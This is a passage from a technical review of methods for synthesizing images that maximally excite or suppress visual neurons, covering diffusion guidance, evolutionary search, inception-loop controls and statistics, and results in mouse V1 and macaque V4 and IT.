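E is the negative of the predicted response, so subtracting ε̄ removes noise and raises the prediction at the same time. The method scales the gradient to length 1, so λ alone sets the size of the gradient term.

The predictive model was fitted to responses to clean photographs, and its predictions for a picture covered in noise would mean little. The method therefore gives it x̂₀, an estimate of what the picture will look like without the noise:

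x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε(xₜ, t)) / √ᾱₜ

Here ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the picture remains under the noise at step t. This estimate lets experimenters use existing predictive models unchanged, instead of showing animals thousands of noisy pictures and fitting a new model to the responses.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested the method on 90 V4 neurons. They computed images with one group of five models and scored them with another group, which had either the same design or a different one. When the design changed, the diffusion images kept more of their predicted effect than gradient-ascent images did. This suggests that diffusion images depend less on the quirks of one design, although models of both designs were trained on the same recordings and could still share errors. The diffusion images also took 4.7 times less computing. Speed matters because computing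 MEIs for thousands of neurons can take weeks, and by then the experimenters may have lost the cells or the cells' tuning may have shifted.

Researchers have applied the same idea to human brains, using models fitted to functional MRI. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing many neurons, so the target is a whole region. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) introduced the method, BrainDiVE. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used it with a newer predictive model, generating 200 images for each group of regions and displaying the five with the highest predicted activation. The images showed the kinds of objects earlier studies had linked to those regions. This is a modest test, since a diffusion model trained on photographs tends to produce recognizable objects anyway. If it produces faces for a face region,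 the predictive model has learned that faces excite the region more than other objects do, but the images don't show which parts of a face matter.

Repeating the search can help separate essential features from accidental ones. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) ran activation maximization repeatedly for each of several regions in TRIBE v2, a model of human brain activity. For a face region, the layout changed from run to run, but facial features appeared every time. Images for V4 had curves two to three times as large as the patterns for V1. The method separated neighboring areas less well, and some images for V1 and V2 were hard to tell apart.

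### Building the constraint into the model

Modelers can make the predictive model harder to exploit instead of restricting the images. They can do this, for example, by using features from an adversarially trained network, which is trained on images altered to fool it. These features change less in response to small meaningless patterns, so gradient ascent has fewer such patterns to combine.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues compared their new model with an existing V4 model of this type. The existing model used 1,024 features from a middle layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, an object-recognition network, with a readout fitted for each neuron. The new model learned its features from the recordings and had a more flexible readout, which could take features from different parts of the image depending on the picture. Although the older model was protected against misleading patterns, the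 new one predicted the responses of 1,244 neurons to natural images 12% better. It also better predicted real responses to a set of seven photographs and 48 MEIs made with the older model.

Constraints on the image can also hide a model's biases, as Pierzchlewicz and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Speckled noise is an obvious sign that something is wrong with the model, but a diffusion model can turn the same faulty gradient into a plausible picture of an animal. A lightly constrained image may therefore be worth computing too, as a diagnostic, even if the experimenters never show it to an animal.

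### Exciting one site and holding the others down

A neuron's MEI may excite its neighbors just as strongly. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) tried the harder task of creating images that would drive one V4 recording site (a place where an electrode picks up one or a few cells) while keeping activity low at the other recorded sites, including those with overlapping receptive fields. They also tried to drive single sites above the activity that natural images produce. They report success at both, although the control was not yet perfect.

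A simple formula can illustrate the goal, though it isn't the one they used:

J(x) = f₁(x) − β · average of the other sites' predicted responses

The weight β sets how much the other sites count. Suppose the target site is the linear neuron with weights (3, 4), and one other site has weights (4, 0). The target's own MEI, (0.6, 0.8), produces responses of 5 from the target and 2.4 from the other site. With β = 0.5, the best image becomes (0.24, 0.97), which lowers the target's response by 8%, to 4.6, and the other site's by 60%, to 1.0.

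Separating two sites reduces the target's response more when their weights are more similar. If the neighbor's weights were (4, 3), the same β would barely separate them, giving responses of 4.8 for the target and 4.3 for the neighbor. Raising β to 1 would bring the neighbor below zero but leave the target at only 0.7.

Independent control is also a demanding test of a predictive model, because an error in the predictions for any site can spoil the result. An ordinary MEI requires accurate predictions for only one site.

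### Search without a predictive model

Experimenters can also skip the model and score images by the neuron's recorded responses. This avoids the model's errors but provides no gradient, because the response to an image doesn't show how changing each pixel would alter that response. Experimenters instead have to create variations, show them, and keep the ones that excite the neuron most.

Choosing good images by hand is difficult in the higher visual areas. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A person looking at these pictures may not see what they have in common.

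In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to search the 4,096-number codes that the generator turns into images. They recorded from electrodes in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT) and began each experiment with 40 gray textures. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for up to 200 milliseconds, while the monkey kept its gaze on a spot. An image's score was the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds.

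The algorithm then made the next 40 codes by keeping the ten with the highest scores and breeding 30 new ones. Each new code had two parents, and higher-scoring codes were more likely to become parents. A new code took about three quarters of its numbers from one parent and the rest from the other. Each number then had a one in four chance of a random change.

The scores were noisy because each image appeared only once per generation. An ordinary image could score well by luck, but it had to score well again in the next generation to stay among the ten survivors. A search ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 presentations of synthetic images, and took one to three hours. In each generation the monkeys also saw 40 reference images, such as faces, places and line drawings. Responses to these images showed whether the neuron had become more or less responsive overall, a change that could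 otherwise be mistaken for progress in the search or hide it.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments in the IT of six monkeys. The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of them, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to the reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly. The highest response to any synthetic image differed significantly from the highest response to any reference image in 25 experiments, and was higher in 24 of those.

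The exception was a site that responded best to photographs of an animal caretaker wearing the institution's mask and gown. It fired only four more spikes per second to these photographs than to the evolved images, which looked somewhat like the caretaker. For another neuron, which responded to photographs of monkeys' heads and torsos, the images evolved on three days were similar. Each showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots.

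These results show that the search finds strong images, but a better one could always exist. Ponce and colleagues therefore tested the method where they could check its results independently. They first ran it on units of CaffeNet, treating them as neurons. For first-layer units, which are linear filters, it found images that matched the known optimum. They then ran six experiments in V1, where they could measure each site's preferred orientation with gratings. The orientations in the part of the evolved image that covered the receptive field correlated with that measurement at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairs. This supports the method for one simple property, but no comparable check exists for IT.

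In several experiments, only half of the evolved image was informative. The neurons responded mainly to the side of the scene opposite their hemisphere, so the scores did not constrain the other half. Ponce and colleagues advise readers to cover that half when looking at the images. With a predictive model, experimenters could compute a mask instead.

### Evolved images against model-made ones

Ponce and colleagues also compared their method with the model-based approach at two IT sites in one monkey. During each search, they recorded responses to photographs, then fitted those responses with a weighted sum of features from AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet. They used this model to compute images in three ways: by optimizing the pixels directly, by optimizing them while shifting the image slightly at each step (a technique from work on artificial networks), and by optimizing the generator's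 code. They then showed the monkey all the images, 25 to 36 times each.

The evolved images excited the sites more than the images optimized with the predictive model, either directly in pixels or through the generator. The model underestimated the responses to the evolved images and overestimated the responses to the images optimized with it. The evolved images and one set of the model-optimized images came from the same generator, so the constraint on the images can't explain the difference between them. The likely cause is the predictive model, which was fairly simple and used borrowed features. Two sites in one monkey are too few to settle which method is better, especially now that predictive models have improved.

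### Choosing a search algorithm

Later studies tested how well the genetic algorithm worked. Algorithms are hard to compare on real neurons because sessions are short and nobody knows the best possible response, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, used units of artificial networks as stand-ins and limited the search to 10,000 image presentations. For one CaffeNet unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 1.4 million photographs produced an activation of 40.6, while the search found an image that produced 72.4.

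Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two methods that estimate a gradient by testing small random changes to the code. Without noise, both methods did better than the genetic algorithm in late layers and worse in early ones. With noise like that of real neurons, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as either method in every layer they tested. The simpler of the two gradient methods often failed to find good images, presumably because the noise hid the effects of small changes. Even when a good image produced only five spikes on average, the genetic algorithm found images better than any photograph for about half the units in all but the deepest layer they tested.

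In *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, Wang and Ponce (2022) tried a wider range of algorithms with only 3,000 image presentations. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) performed best. It keeps a current guess at the code, generates variations around it, scores the resulting images, and moves the guess toward the variations that scored best. Averaged over units and noise levels, CMA reached responses 66% higher than the genetic algorithm did. Its lead was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level.

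They then ran the two algorithms side by side on neurons in V1, V4 and IT. In 12 experiments with two monkeys, a variant of CMA reached final responses 44% higher than the other algorithm's. This was close to the figure from the noisiest simulations, so artificial units had been good stand-ins for neurons in comparing the algorithms. They excluded two further experiments because neither algorithm raised the response.

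CMA's success had little to do with covariance matrix adaptation, the feature it is named after. This feature stretches the cloud of codes along promising directions, but in 4,096 dimensions the standard settings make it adapt so slowly that the cloud stays almost perfectly round. Wang and Ponce found that the size of the steps mattered more. As the search goes on, the codes grow longer, so a step of the same size turns the code through a smaller angle. The search therefore begins with large changes and ends with small refinements. They built this progression into a new algorithm, which did clearly better than CMA on noise-free units but had little or no advantage on noisy ones.

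### What each route costs

A typical evolution experiment uses 1,000 to 3,000 image presentations and takes 20 to 40 minutes, according to Wang and Ponce. For one neuron, this is much quicker than an inception loop, which runs over two days, and the final image has already excited the neuron. But each search finds an image for only one target, so running one for each of the 150 neurons that Walker and colleagues selected in each mouse would take 50 to 100 hours. Their first recording session took about an hour and a half and supplied the data for all 150 MEIs.

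The target can be a group of neurons. Ponce and colleagues scored images by the average response of up to 32 sites, and the response rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in three monkeys. This gives one image that suits the group but doesn't show what each site prefers.

Noise and the small number of presentations limit the direct search. If there are fewer presentations than numbers in the code, the search can't test every direction, and it may settle on a good image when a better one exists. Repeating the search from a different set of codes helps to check for this. In their simulations, Xiao and Kreiman found that different starts changed the final response by less than about 10%, but the images were not identical. For units in the later layers, an image halfway between two such solutions produced a weaker response than either, so there may be several separate peaks, of which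 a single search finds only one.

With a predictive model, repeating the search takes only computing time, so experimenters can test any number of images, but all the predictions share the model's errors. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining model-based search with search on the neuron itself, and their tests hint at how. In the later layers, searches that started from the unit's 20 best photographs out of 1.4 million reached higher responses than searches from random codes. A predictive model could pick out a neuron's best photographs overnight from a set that large, which is too many to show a monkey.

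## Showing the images to the animal: controls, statistics and results

On the second day of an inception loop, the experimenters show the animal the images they computed overnight. An MEI might excite the neuron more than the comparison images do simply because it has more contrast, or less simply because the experimenters are no longer recording the same cell. They design much of the second day's experiment to rule out explanations like these.

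### Finding the same neurons again

To record the same neurons on different days, the microscope must return to them to within a few micrometers. Walker and colleagues took a detailed three-dimensional image of the tissue each day. A program located the recorded cells in these images and paired each one with the closest cell from the other day. It repeated this with several images and kept the most frequent pairing. The microscope scanned ten planes only 5 micrometers apart, so a cell often appeared in three or more of them and was hard to miss.

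Cells lie close together, so matching them by position alone can lead to errors. The team also compared the cells' responses to a set of photographs that the mouse saw on different days. In general, each cell responded most like its supposed match.

The screen also had to be positioned relative to the mouse's eye so that each MEI fell on the receptive field it was meant for. In each session, the experimenters flashed dark dots at 100 positions on the screen to find where they excited the recorded patch of cortex. They then moved the screen so that its center was at that location, with a precision of about 2.5 degrees.

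When a probe stays in the brain for only one session, experimenters can't record from the same cells the next day. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues used such probes in macaques for *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, so they went from the first recordings to testing the computed images in a day. The monkey first saw 9,000 images, which took about 24 minutes of steady gaze. The experimenters then trained their models, which took about two minutes for each session's data, and computed images for the six neurons the models predicted best. They showed the monkey these images with the probe still in place.

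Each contact on the probe picks up spikes from several cells, and a program sorts them by shape. The team ran this program on the first part of the session and again on the whole session. They counted a unit from each run as the same neuron if at least 95% of each unit's spikes also belonged to the other. Over 24 sessions, 82 neurons met this criterion. The team then compared each neuron's responses to 75 photographs that the monkey saw in both parts of the session. For 27 of the 82, about a third, the correlation was below the required 0.5, so they were unusable. The match was wrong, the cell had changed, or its responses were too noisy to tell.

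### Rival images

Walker and colleagues gave all the synthesized images the same brightness and contrast and showed them in random order. A mouse's arousal affects its neurons' responses, so if all the MEIs came early in the session and all the comparison images late, a change in arousal could look like a difference between the images.

The experiment then compared each neuron's response to its MEI with its responses to several control images, including one of the neuron's linear receptive field. If the neuron only filtered the picture linearly, this control would excite it as much as the MEI. A stronger response to the MEI is therefore evidence that the model's nonlinear features correspond to something in the real neuron. Walker and colleagues point out that this comparison also tests the standard model of complex cells, whose most exciting image is a Gabor pattern too.

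The linear receptive field comes from noisy recordings, however, so it could excite the neuron less than the MEI just because it is a poor estimate. The experimenters tested the textbook account more fairly by searching for the best Gabor pattern directly. They varied its position, size, orientation, stripe spacing and offset over a fine grid and kept the pattern with the highest predicted response. If this noise-free pattern also excites the neuron less than the MEI, noise in the estimated receptive field can't be the reason.

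For each neuron, the program cropped 5,000 new photographs to the outline of the MEI, matched their contrast, and picked the best photograph, the one with the highest predicted response. If this photograph excited the neuron as much as the MEI did, the experimenters could have found an equally good image without synthesizing one. Cropping might also remove surroundings that would have strengthened the response, so they tested the uncropped photograph as well.

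The experimenters used the same model to choose the MEI, the Gabor pattern and the photographs. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but an error in the model could have led them to miss a Gabor pattern or photograph that excites the neuron more than the ones they chose. An MEI that outperforms the chosen Gabor pattern may therefore not outperform every Gabor pattern.

The other neurons' MEIs serve as controls without extra recording, because every neuron is recorded during the whole sequence of images. They have the same kind of sharp detail as neuron 7's own MEI, so if neuron 7 responded to them as strongly, the model would have found images that excite V1 neurons in general. The comparison is more informative for neurons that respond to the same part of the screen. When the receptive fields are far apart, a neuron may respond weakly to another's MEI simply because it is in the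 wrong place.

### How many times to show each image

Walker and colleagues showed 150 MEIs and 150 linear receptive fields 20 times each, making 6,000 presentations. Each presentation took about 0.9 seconds, including the gray screen that followed, so the comparison took 90 minutes. They also showed 100 photographs ten times each, which added 15 minutes.

Even 20 repeats are few for a noisy neuron. The standard approximation for the number of repeats per image is

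n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the neuron's average responses to two images, divided by the trial-to-trial standard deviation of its responses to a single image. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With n = 20, d is √(15.68/20), or about 0.9, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 times that standard deviation.

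Neuron 7's responses to a picture have a variance of 12, so their standard deviation is about 3.5. If its true average response is 8 to the MEI and 5 to the Gabor pattern, d is 0.87 and the experimenters need 21 repeats. If the average for the Gabor pattern is 6.5 instead, they need 84 repeats, and showing 300 images that many times each would take more than six hours.

To detect smaller differences, experimenters can repeat the test on another day and pool the results, as Walker and colleagues did for three of their five mice. With 40 repeats, the detectable difference falls to 0.63 standard deviations. They can also test fewer neurons. Testing 30 instead of 150 would leave time for 100 repeats of each image and lower the detectable difference to 0.4, but it would give a less reliable estimate of how much neurons differ.

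A test across the whole group of neurons can detect smaller effects than tests of individual neurons. If most neurons respond a little more to their MEIs, the pattern may be clear even when few of the individual differences are significant. Walker and colleagues reported both kinds of test. The group test can show that neurons tend to respond more to their MEIs, while the individual tests identify neurons for which the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

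### Results in mouse V1

Across the group of neurons, the MEIs evoked stronger responses than the control images in all four comparisons. The comparison with linear receptive fields used five mice, while the other three used 150 neurons in a single mouse, with one session for each comparison.

| Rival image | Neurons that responded more to the MEI | Significantly more to the MEI | Significantly more to the rival |
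|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

If the MEI and the image it was compared with excited every neuron equally, a test with a 5% threshold would still find a significant difference in each direction in about 2.5% of neurons, which is 19 out of 750 or 4 out of 150. The 228 neurons that responded significantly more to the MEI than to the linear receptive field far exceed this number, and the 10 with the opposite result are no more than chance would produce. In the comparisons with photographs, however, 11 neurons responded significantly more to the photograph, where chance would give about 4, so a few neurons probably did respond more to a photograph than to their MEI.

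The photographs also resembled the MEIs, which Walker and colleagues found striking because the program had searched only 5,000 photographs. Corners, textures and curved strokes like those in the MEIs therefore occur in ordinary scenes, so the ones in the MEIs are less likely to be artifacts of the synthesis.

The MEIs excited the neurons more than the linear receptive fields did, but not because they were better estimates of the neurons' linear filters. When the team used each image as a filter to predict responses to 100 photographs, the linear receptive fields predicted the responses better. An MEI shows where a nonlinear neuron's response peaks, but it gives little information about how the neuron responds to other images.

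The percentages don't show what share of all mouse V1 neurons would respond more to their MEIs, because Walker and colleagues selected the neurons strictly. They started with the more reliable half of the recorded cells and kept those in the top 30% for prediction accuracy under both the nonlinear and the linear model. They removed cells near the edges of the scan and cells too close to one another. From the remaining 206 to 346 candidates per mouse, they took the 150 with the largest gap in accuracy between the two models. Choosing neurons by that gap favors the MEI, because nonlinear features matter most for these neurons. Requiring a good linear prediction has the opposite effect, because it excludes neurons that a linear model describes badly.

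The team also compared predicted and recorded responses across the 150 MEIs. The correlation averaged 0.68 over the neurons and reached 0.89 for one example neuron. The model had never trained on synthesized images, so this is good evidence that it could predict responses to images unlike its training photographs. But correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions, so it can be high even when the predicted responses are much too strong or too weak.

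### A larger experiment and a hidden shortfall

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic test with 500 V1 neurons in eight mice. The neurons again responded more to their own MEIs than to those of other neurons. The median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.74. Several of the researchers, including Walker, had worked on the 2019 experiment, and they used much the same model and recording method. The result shows that the procedure works in more animals, but a replication by an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence.

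The experiment also tested whether the predicted response sizes were accurate. For each neuron, the team computed variants of the MEI that looked as different as possible while keeping at least 85% of its predicted response. In two mice, they showed ten variants per neuron, 20 times each. When they took one variant per neuron at random, the 149 neurons responded on average at 74% of the level for the MEI, but the difference from 85% was not significant (p = 0.19). Across all 500 neurons, with 20 variants shown once each, the average was 75%. The shortfall was about the same, but it was significant in this larger sample (p = 0.0005).

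Most variants probably fell short of the 85% mark, although only 18% of the 1,490 produced a response significantly below it. With 20 repeats, the test could not detect the shortfall in most individual images. Ding and colleagues checked this by drawing random samples from the recorded responses to the MEIs and working out how weak a variant's response would have to be for their test to flag it 18% of the time. The answer was between 64% and 73% of the MEI response.

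### Driving chosen sites in macaques

Bashivan and colleagues drove chosen sites in macaque V4 above their natural activity levels and controlled sites independently of one another. This independent control worked even when the sites' receptive fields overlapped, so it can't have come simply from placing a pattern where only one site could respond to it. The researchers expected more accurate models to improve the control.

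Their electrodes stayed in the brain permanently, which made it easier to return to a site. But as Willeke and colleagues point out, the signal at each site probably combined the activity of several neurons. If one of those neurons prefers a curve and another prefers a texture, the best image for the site may contain both, even though no single neuron prefers the combination. The experiment is therefore a strong test of whether the model can be used to control a site's activity, but a weaker test of what individual neurons prefer.

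Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, 2025) measured the same kind of control in inferotemporal cortex (IT), again using sites that could combine several neurons. DiCarlo worked on both this study and the V4 experiment. In six two-day experiments with three monkeys, the team used a fitted model to compute slight changes to new photographs that should raise activity at a chosen site without changing activity at the others. They then showed the monkeys both the original and the altered photographs.

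In one example with seven sites and 50 photographs, the altered photographs were nearly indistinguishable by eye from the originals, but their effects on the targeted sites were large:

| Targeted site | Range of responses to the originals, spikes per second | Average response to the altered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 |
| Site 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 |
| Site 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 |

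For sites 1 and 2, the average altered photograph produced a stronger response than the best original. For site 3, the response was nearly as strong. Activity at the non-target sites typically changed very little. The originals are a good control because each altered photograph differs from its original only in the small changes made using the model.

The team then tried to produce chosen patterns of activity across ten sites. They measured the changes in units of σ, which reflect how much the sites' responses normally vary. Activity moved by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction. Unwanted changes were about 1.1σ for a single photograph, but averaging over photographs canceled some of them out and left about 0.5σ.

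The model had predicted larger effects and smaller side effects. In simulations, the intended change was about 4σ to 10σ, depending on the pattern. But the model mostly predicted correctly which patterns would be easy or hard to produce. In preliminary tests, lowering a site's activity usually worked less well than raising it.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested a condition closer to natural viewing than the usual laboratory sequences of unrelated photographs. They photographed 12 ordinary scenes with a phone and cut each into eight views, as if the eye were moving around the scene. The monkeys saw each view for about 180 milliseconds, with almost no gap between views. The team used the MIT logo as the target, treating each of its 11 columns as a pattern of activity across six sites. The model predicted a nearly perfect logo, and the logo was recognizable in the recorded activity.

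### Single neurons in V4

Willeke and colleagues separated the spikes of individual V4 neurons, so their test avoids the problem of mixed sites. After the matching checks they had 55 neurons, all from one monkey. They compared each neuron's MEI with seven photographs, which the model had picked from 5,000 and the program had cropped and matched in contrast. The monkey also saw the MEIs and photographs chosen for the other neurons in the session.

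The neurons responded more strongly to their own MEIs than to the photographs chosen for them, a highly significant difference across the group. They responded even less to images made or chosen for other neurons. The model's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.61 on average, both for ordinary photographs and for the synthesized and selected images, so by this measure they were no worse for images optimized to produce extreme responses. The predicted firing rates were sometimes too high or too low, probably because some neurons' overall activity had drifted during the session. Such drift would affect responses to the MEIs and the photographs alike, because the experimenters had mixed the images together.

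The test used 55 neurons, compared with more than 1,200 in the main part of the study, and the team counted them separately in the methods section. Each model in the test was trained on a single session, while the models for the main dataset were trained on all its sessions together and used larger images. The test neurons were also the best-predicted ones in their sessions, while the average correlation in the main dataset was 0.43. The team computed MEIs for 889 neurons in the main dataset and sorted them into 17 groups. Some of these MEIs looked like eyes. The successful test makes these images more credible, but it did not check them individually.

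eLife's assessment of *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* called the evidence "generally solid", but both reviewers worried about the study's reliance on a single network, an adversarially trained ResNet50. The study reports that V4 neurons fall into groups resembling those found among units of image-recognition networks. One reviewer asked whether this resemblance came from the network itself, since its features had been used to produce the MEIs. The in vivo test partly answers this concern. The neurons responded more to the MEIs than to the photographs, so the MEIs didn't just reflect the network's features. But a model with different features might have produced different-looking images that worked equally well, and testing that would require comparing such models in the same neurons.

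Cowley and colleagues' results in V4 are less favorable to synthesis. Their synthesized images produced about 2.5 times the average response to random photographs, and their best photographs produced 2.4 times. The results of the two V4 experiments may differ partly because Cowley and colleagues chose their photographs from 500,000, while Willeke and colleagues chose theirs from 5,000.

A claim that an MEI beats the best natural image means little without the number of images searched. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million cropped photographs through their model of mouse V1, and 0.006% reached at least 85% of the response predicted for the MEI. At that rate, a set of 5,000 photographs would contain 0.3 of these on average, and a set of 500,000 would contain about 30. The rate may differ for V4 neurons.

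Cowley and colleagues also tested their models on slightly altered photographs. They made two versions of a photograph, one to raise a neuron's predicted response and one to lower it, changing the pixels in each by an average of at most 4% of the full brightness range. The neurons' responses moved strongly in the predicted directions. The models' predictions seem to have been more reliable for these images than for fully synthesized ones.

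### How a loop can fail

An MEI that gets a weak response does not by itself show what went wrong. The other images in the session often do:

- If the experimenters have lost the cell, its responses to the repeated photographs no longer match those from the first session. The model then fails on ordinary photographs as well as on the MEI.
- If the screen has moved or the animal is looking elsewhere, many neurons respond weakly to their MEIs at once. Cropped photographs suffer too, since they occupy the same small area.
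- If the search has exploited an error in the model, predictions for photographs remain accurate, but the MEI gets much less than its predicted response.
- If the search has stopped too early, or its constraints have excluded a better image, a rival beats the MEI and the model agrees that it should. When the model had predicted the opposite, the model itself is at fault.
- If the model has learned only what excites V1 neurons in general, a neuron responds as strongly to other neurons' MEIs as to its own, even when they cover its receptive field.
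- If the model gets the order of the images right but exaggerates the differences, its predictions correlate well with the recordings while the strongest responses fall short. The correlation alone would hide this, as it could have in the IT experiments.
- If the animal's state or the recording changes during the session, responses to all kinds of images rise or fall together. Random order keeps the comparison fair, though the absolute predictions may still be wrong.
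- If there are too few repeats, most individual comparisons are inconclusive, but they may still lean consistently toward the MEI. A failure to find a difference is then weak evidence that two images are equally good.
- If the experimenters never show the images to the animal, none of these signs can appear. *Letting the neural code speak* used its predictive model to test images generated from descriptions of neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* acknowledges this as a limitation and cites closed-loop experiments with comparable models as a reason for confidence. Those experiments support the general approach, but an error in the model's account of a particular neuron could produce both the description and the successful test.

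## Mapping more than the single best image

Two neurons can share an MEI and still respond differently to almost every other image. Experimenters can use the same predictive model to look for images that differ from the MEI but still excite the neuron, images that suppress it, and surroundings that change the MEI's effect. They can also check whether the best image changes when the animal starts to run.

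### Different images that excite the same neuron

Repeating the search for an MEI from different starting images reveals an invariance only if the alternatives all excite the neuron equally. If the response is even slightly weaker for images that differ from the best one, every search ends at that same best image. This may be one reason Walker and colleagues saw few obvious invariances in mouse V1, where Ding and colleagues later found many.

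Ding and colleagues computed their variants of the MEI in sets of 20 per neuron, which they called varied exciting inputs. For each set, their program minimized

L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(c − rᵢ/r_MEI, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here n is 20, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_MEI is the predicted response to the MEI, and c is 0.85. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85% of the MEI's. The second term rewards variety by favoring a larger distance between the two most similar images, where d is the pixel-by-pixel distance inside the MEI's outline. Maximizing the average distance instead could produce a few clusters of near-identical images. The team tried many values of λ for each neuron and kept the largest one that left all 20 images above the 85% threshold.

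Even a neuron without any invariance allows some variety, as the two-pixel neurons show. The linear neuron with weights 3 and 4 gives at least 85% of its best response to any image within 32 degrees of (0.6, 0.8). Two such images, (0.93, 0.36) and (0.09, 1.00), are 1.05 apart. For the neuron that responds with x₁² + x₂², two images can lie on opposite sides of the circle, 2 apart. Ding and colleagues therefore measured variety on a scale set by simulated cells:

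D = (d − d_simple) / (d_complex − d_simple)

where d is the average distance between a neuron's images. A simulated simple cell scores 0 and a simulated complex cell scores 1.

Ding and colleagues analyzed 10,228 V1 neurons from 14 mice and found them spread continuously along this scale. For some neurons, the images were nearly identical, as they would be for a simple cell. A few neurons responded to stripes at any offset, like a complex cell, and others responded to any piece of a particular texture. In many neurons, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the part beside it responded to any piece of a texture, which they call bipartite invariance. An earlier conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022), called the images diverse exciting inputs and described the invariance as phase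 shifts within a limited region.

The team tested the description by building images with the fixed part copied from the MEI and the variable part filled with random pieces of a texture optimized for the neuron. In the animals, these composites produced 86% of the response to the freely synthesized sets. Filling the whole receptive field with the texture produced only 31%. The content of both parts also mattered. Putting patches of photographs in the fixed part lowered the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture in the variable part lowered it to 74%.

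Only particular changes to an MEI preserved the neuron's strong response. Ding and colleagues altered MEIs in random directions, keeping the altered images closer to the MEI than any image in the varied set. In 318 neurons, these images produced 55% of the response to the varied set, and photographs equally close to the MEI produced 63%. A classifier using the activity of the V1 population could tell two of a neuron's varied images apart 80% of the time in the median case, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the varied images didn't just look alike to the mice, despite their blurry vision.

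Most of the neurons tested in the animals had unusually varied images, so the experiment doesn't show how common bipartite neurons are. But the team got similar results when they repeated the test on randomly chosen neurons that were reliable and well predicted.

In 77% of neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. This suggested the neurons might respond to borders between fine and coarse patterns, such as the edge of a feathered bird against a smooth background. The team ran the model on over a million crops of bird photographs in which people had marked the birds' outlines. For 51% of neurons, the division between the two parts matched the bird's outline better in the most exciting crops than in random ones, and for 5% it matched worse. These results come only from the model. Ding and colleagues note a resemblance to "high-low-frequency detectors", units in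 artificial networks that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other.

They also used the MICrONS data to compare invariance with wiring. The variety score rose by 0.16 on average from a neuron to the neurons it contacted, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without a synapse. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that complex cells combine inputs from simple cells, but the difference is small and the data include only 19 sending neurons.

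An experimenter with only the MEI would have assumed that every detail of the texture was part of the neuron's preference. If neuron 7's MEI is a curved stroke with a bright corner at one end, a varied set of images might show that the stroke has to stay where it is, while other pieces of a speckled texture can replace the corner. The neuron would then look more like a border detector than a detector of one odd shape.

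### Images that suppress a neuron

The search can also find the image with the lowest predicted response at the same contrast. For a linear neuron, this least exciting image is the MEI with light and dark reversed, so it adds no information. For the standard complex cell, many unrelated images produce almost no response, and the search returns an arbitrary one. The least exciting image is informative only if the neuron fires at rest and particular patterns reduce that firing.

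In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) found many such neurons in macaques. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two monkeys for each area. After fitting models, they kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose predicted responses to new pictures correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded responses.

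They then predicted each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs and calculated the skewness of those responses, or how lopsided they were. A neuron that responds strongly to a few pictures and hardly at all to the rest has high skewness. The team focused on neurons with skewness below 2, 315 in V1 and 168 in V4. Low-skewness neurons tended to fire more than high-skewness ones while the monkey looked at a gray screen, and photographs both raised and lowered their firing from that level. The cutoff is for convenience, since skewness varies continuously across neurons.

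The team found each neuron's least exciting images by synthesizing them and by picking the photographs with the lowest predicted responses. In V1, these images differed from the most exciting ones in orientation, stripe spacing, stripe offset or texture, often in several at once. In V4, they had different contours, colors or textures. The team also ran about 200,000 computer-rendered scenes through the models and compared the most and least exciting ones for each neuron using DreamSim, a network tuned to match human judgments of similarity. A neuron's ten least exciting scenes resembled one another about as much as its ten most exciting ones did, so low responses also came from a particular kind of picture.

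Knowing a neuron's most and least exciting images helps modestly in predicting its responses to other images. For V4, the team scored the rendered scenes by their similarity to each neuron's most and least exciting scenes. These two scores explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses for neurons with low skewness and 13% for the other neurons. When the reference points were random images, the scores explained only 4% and 2%.

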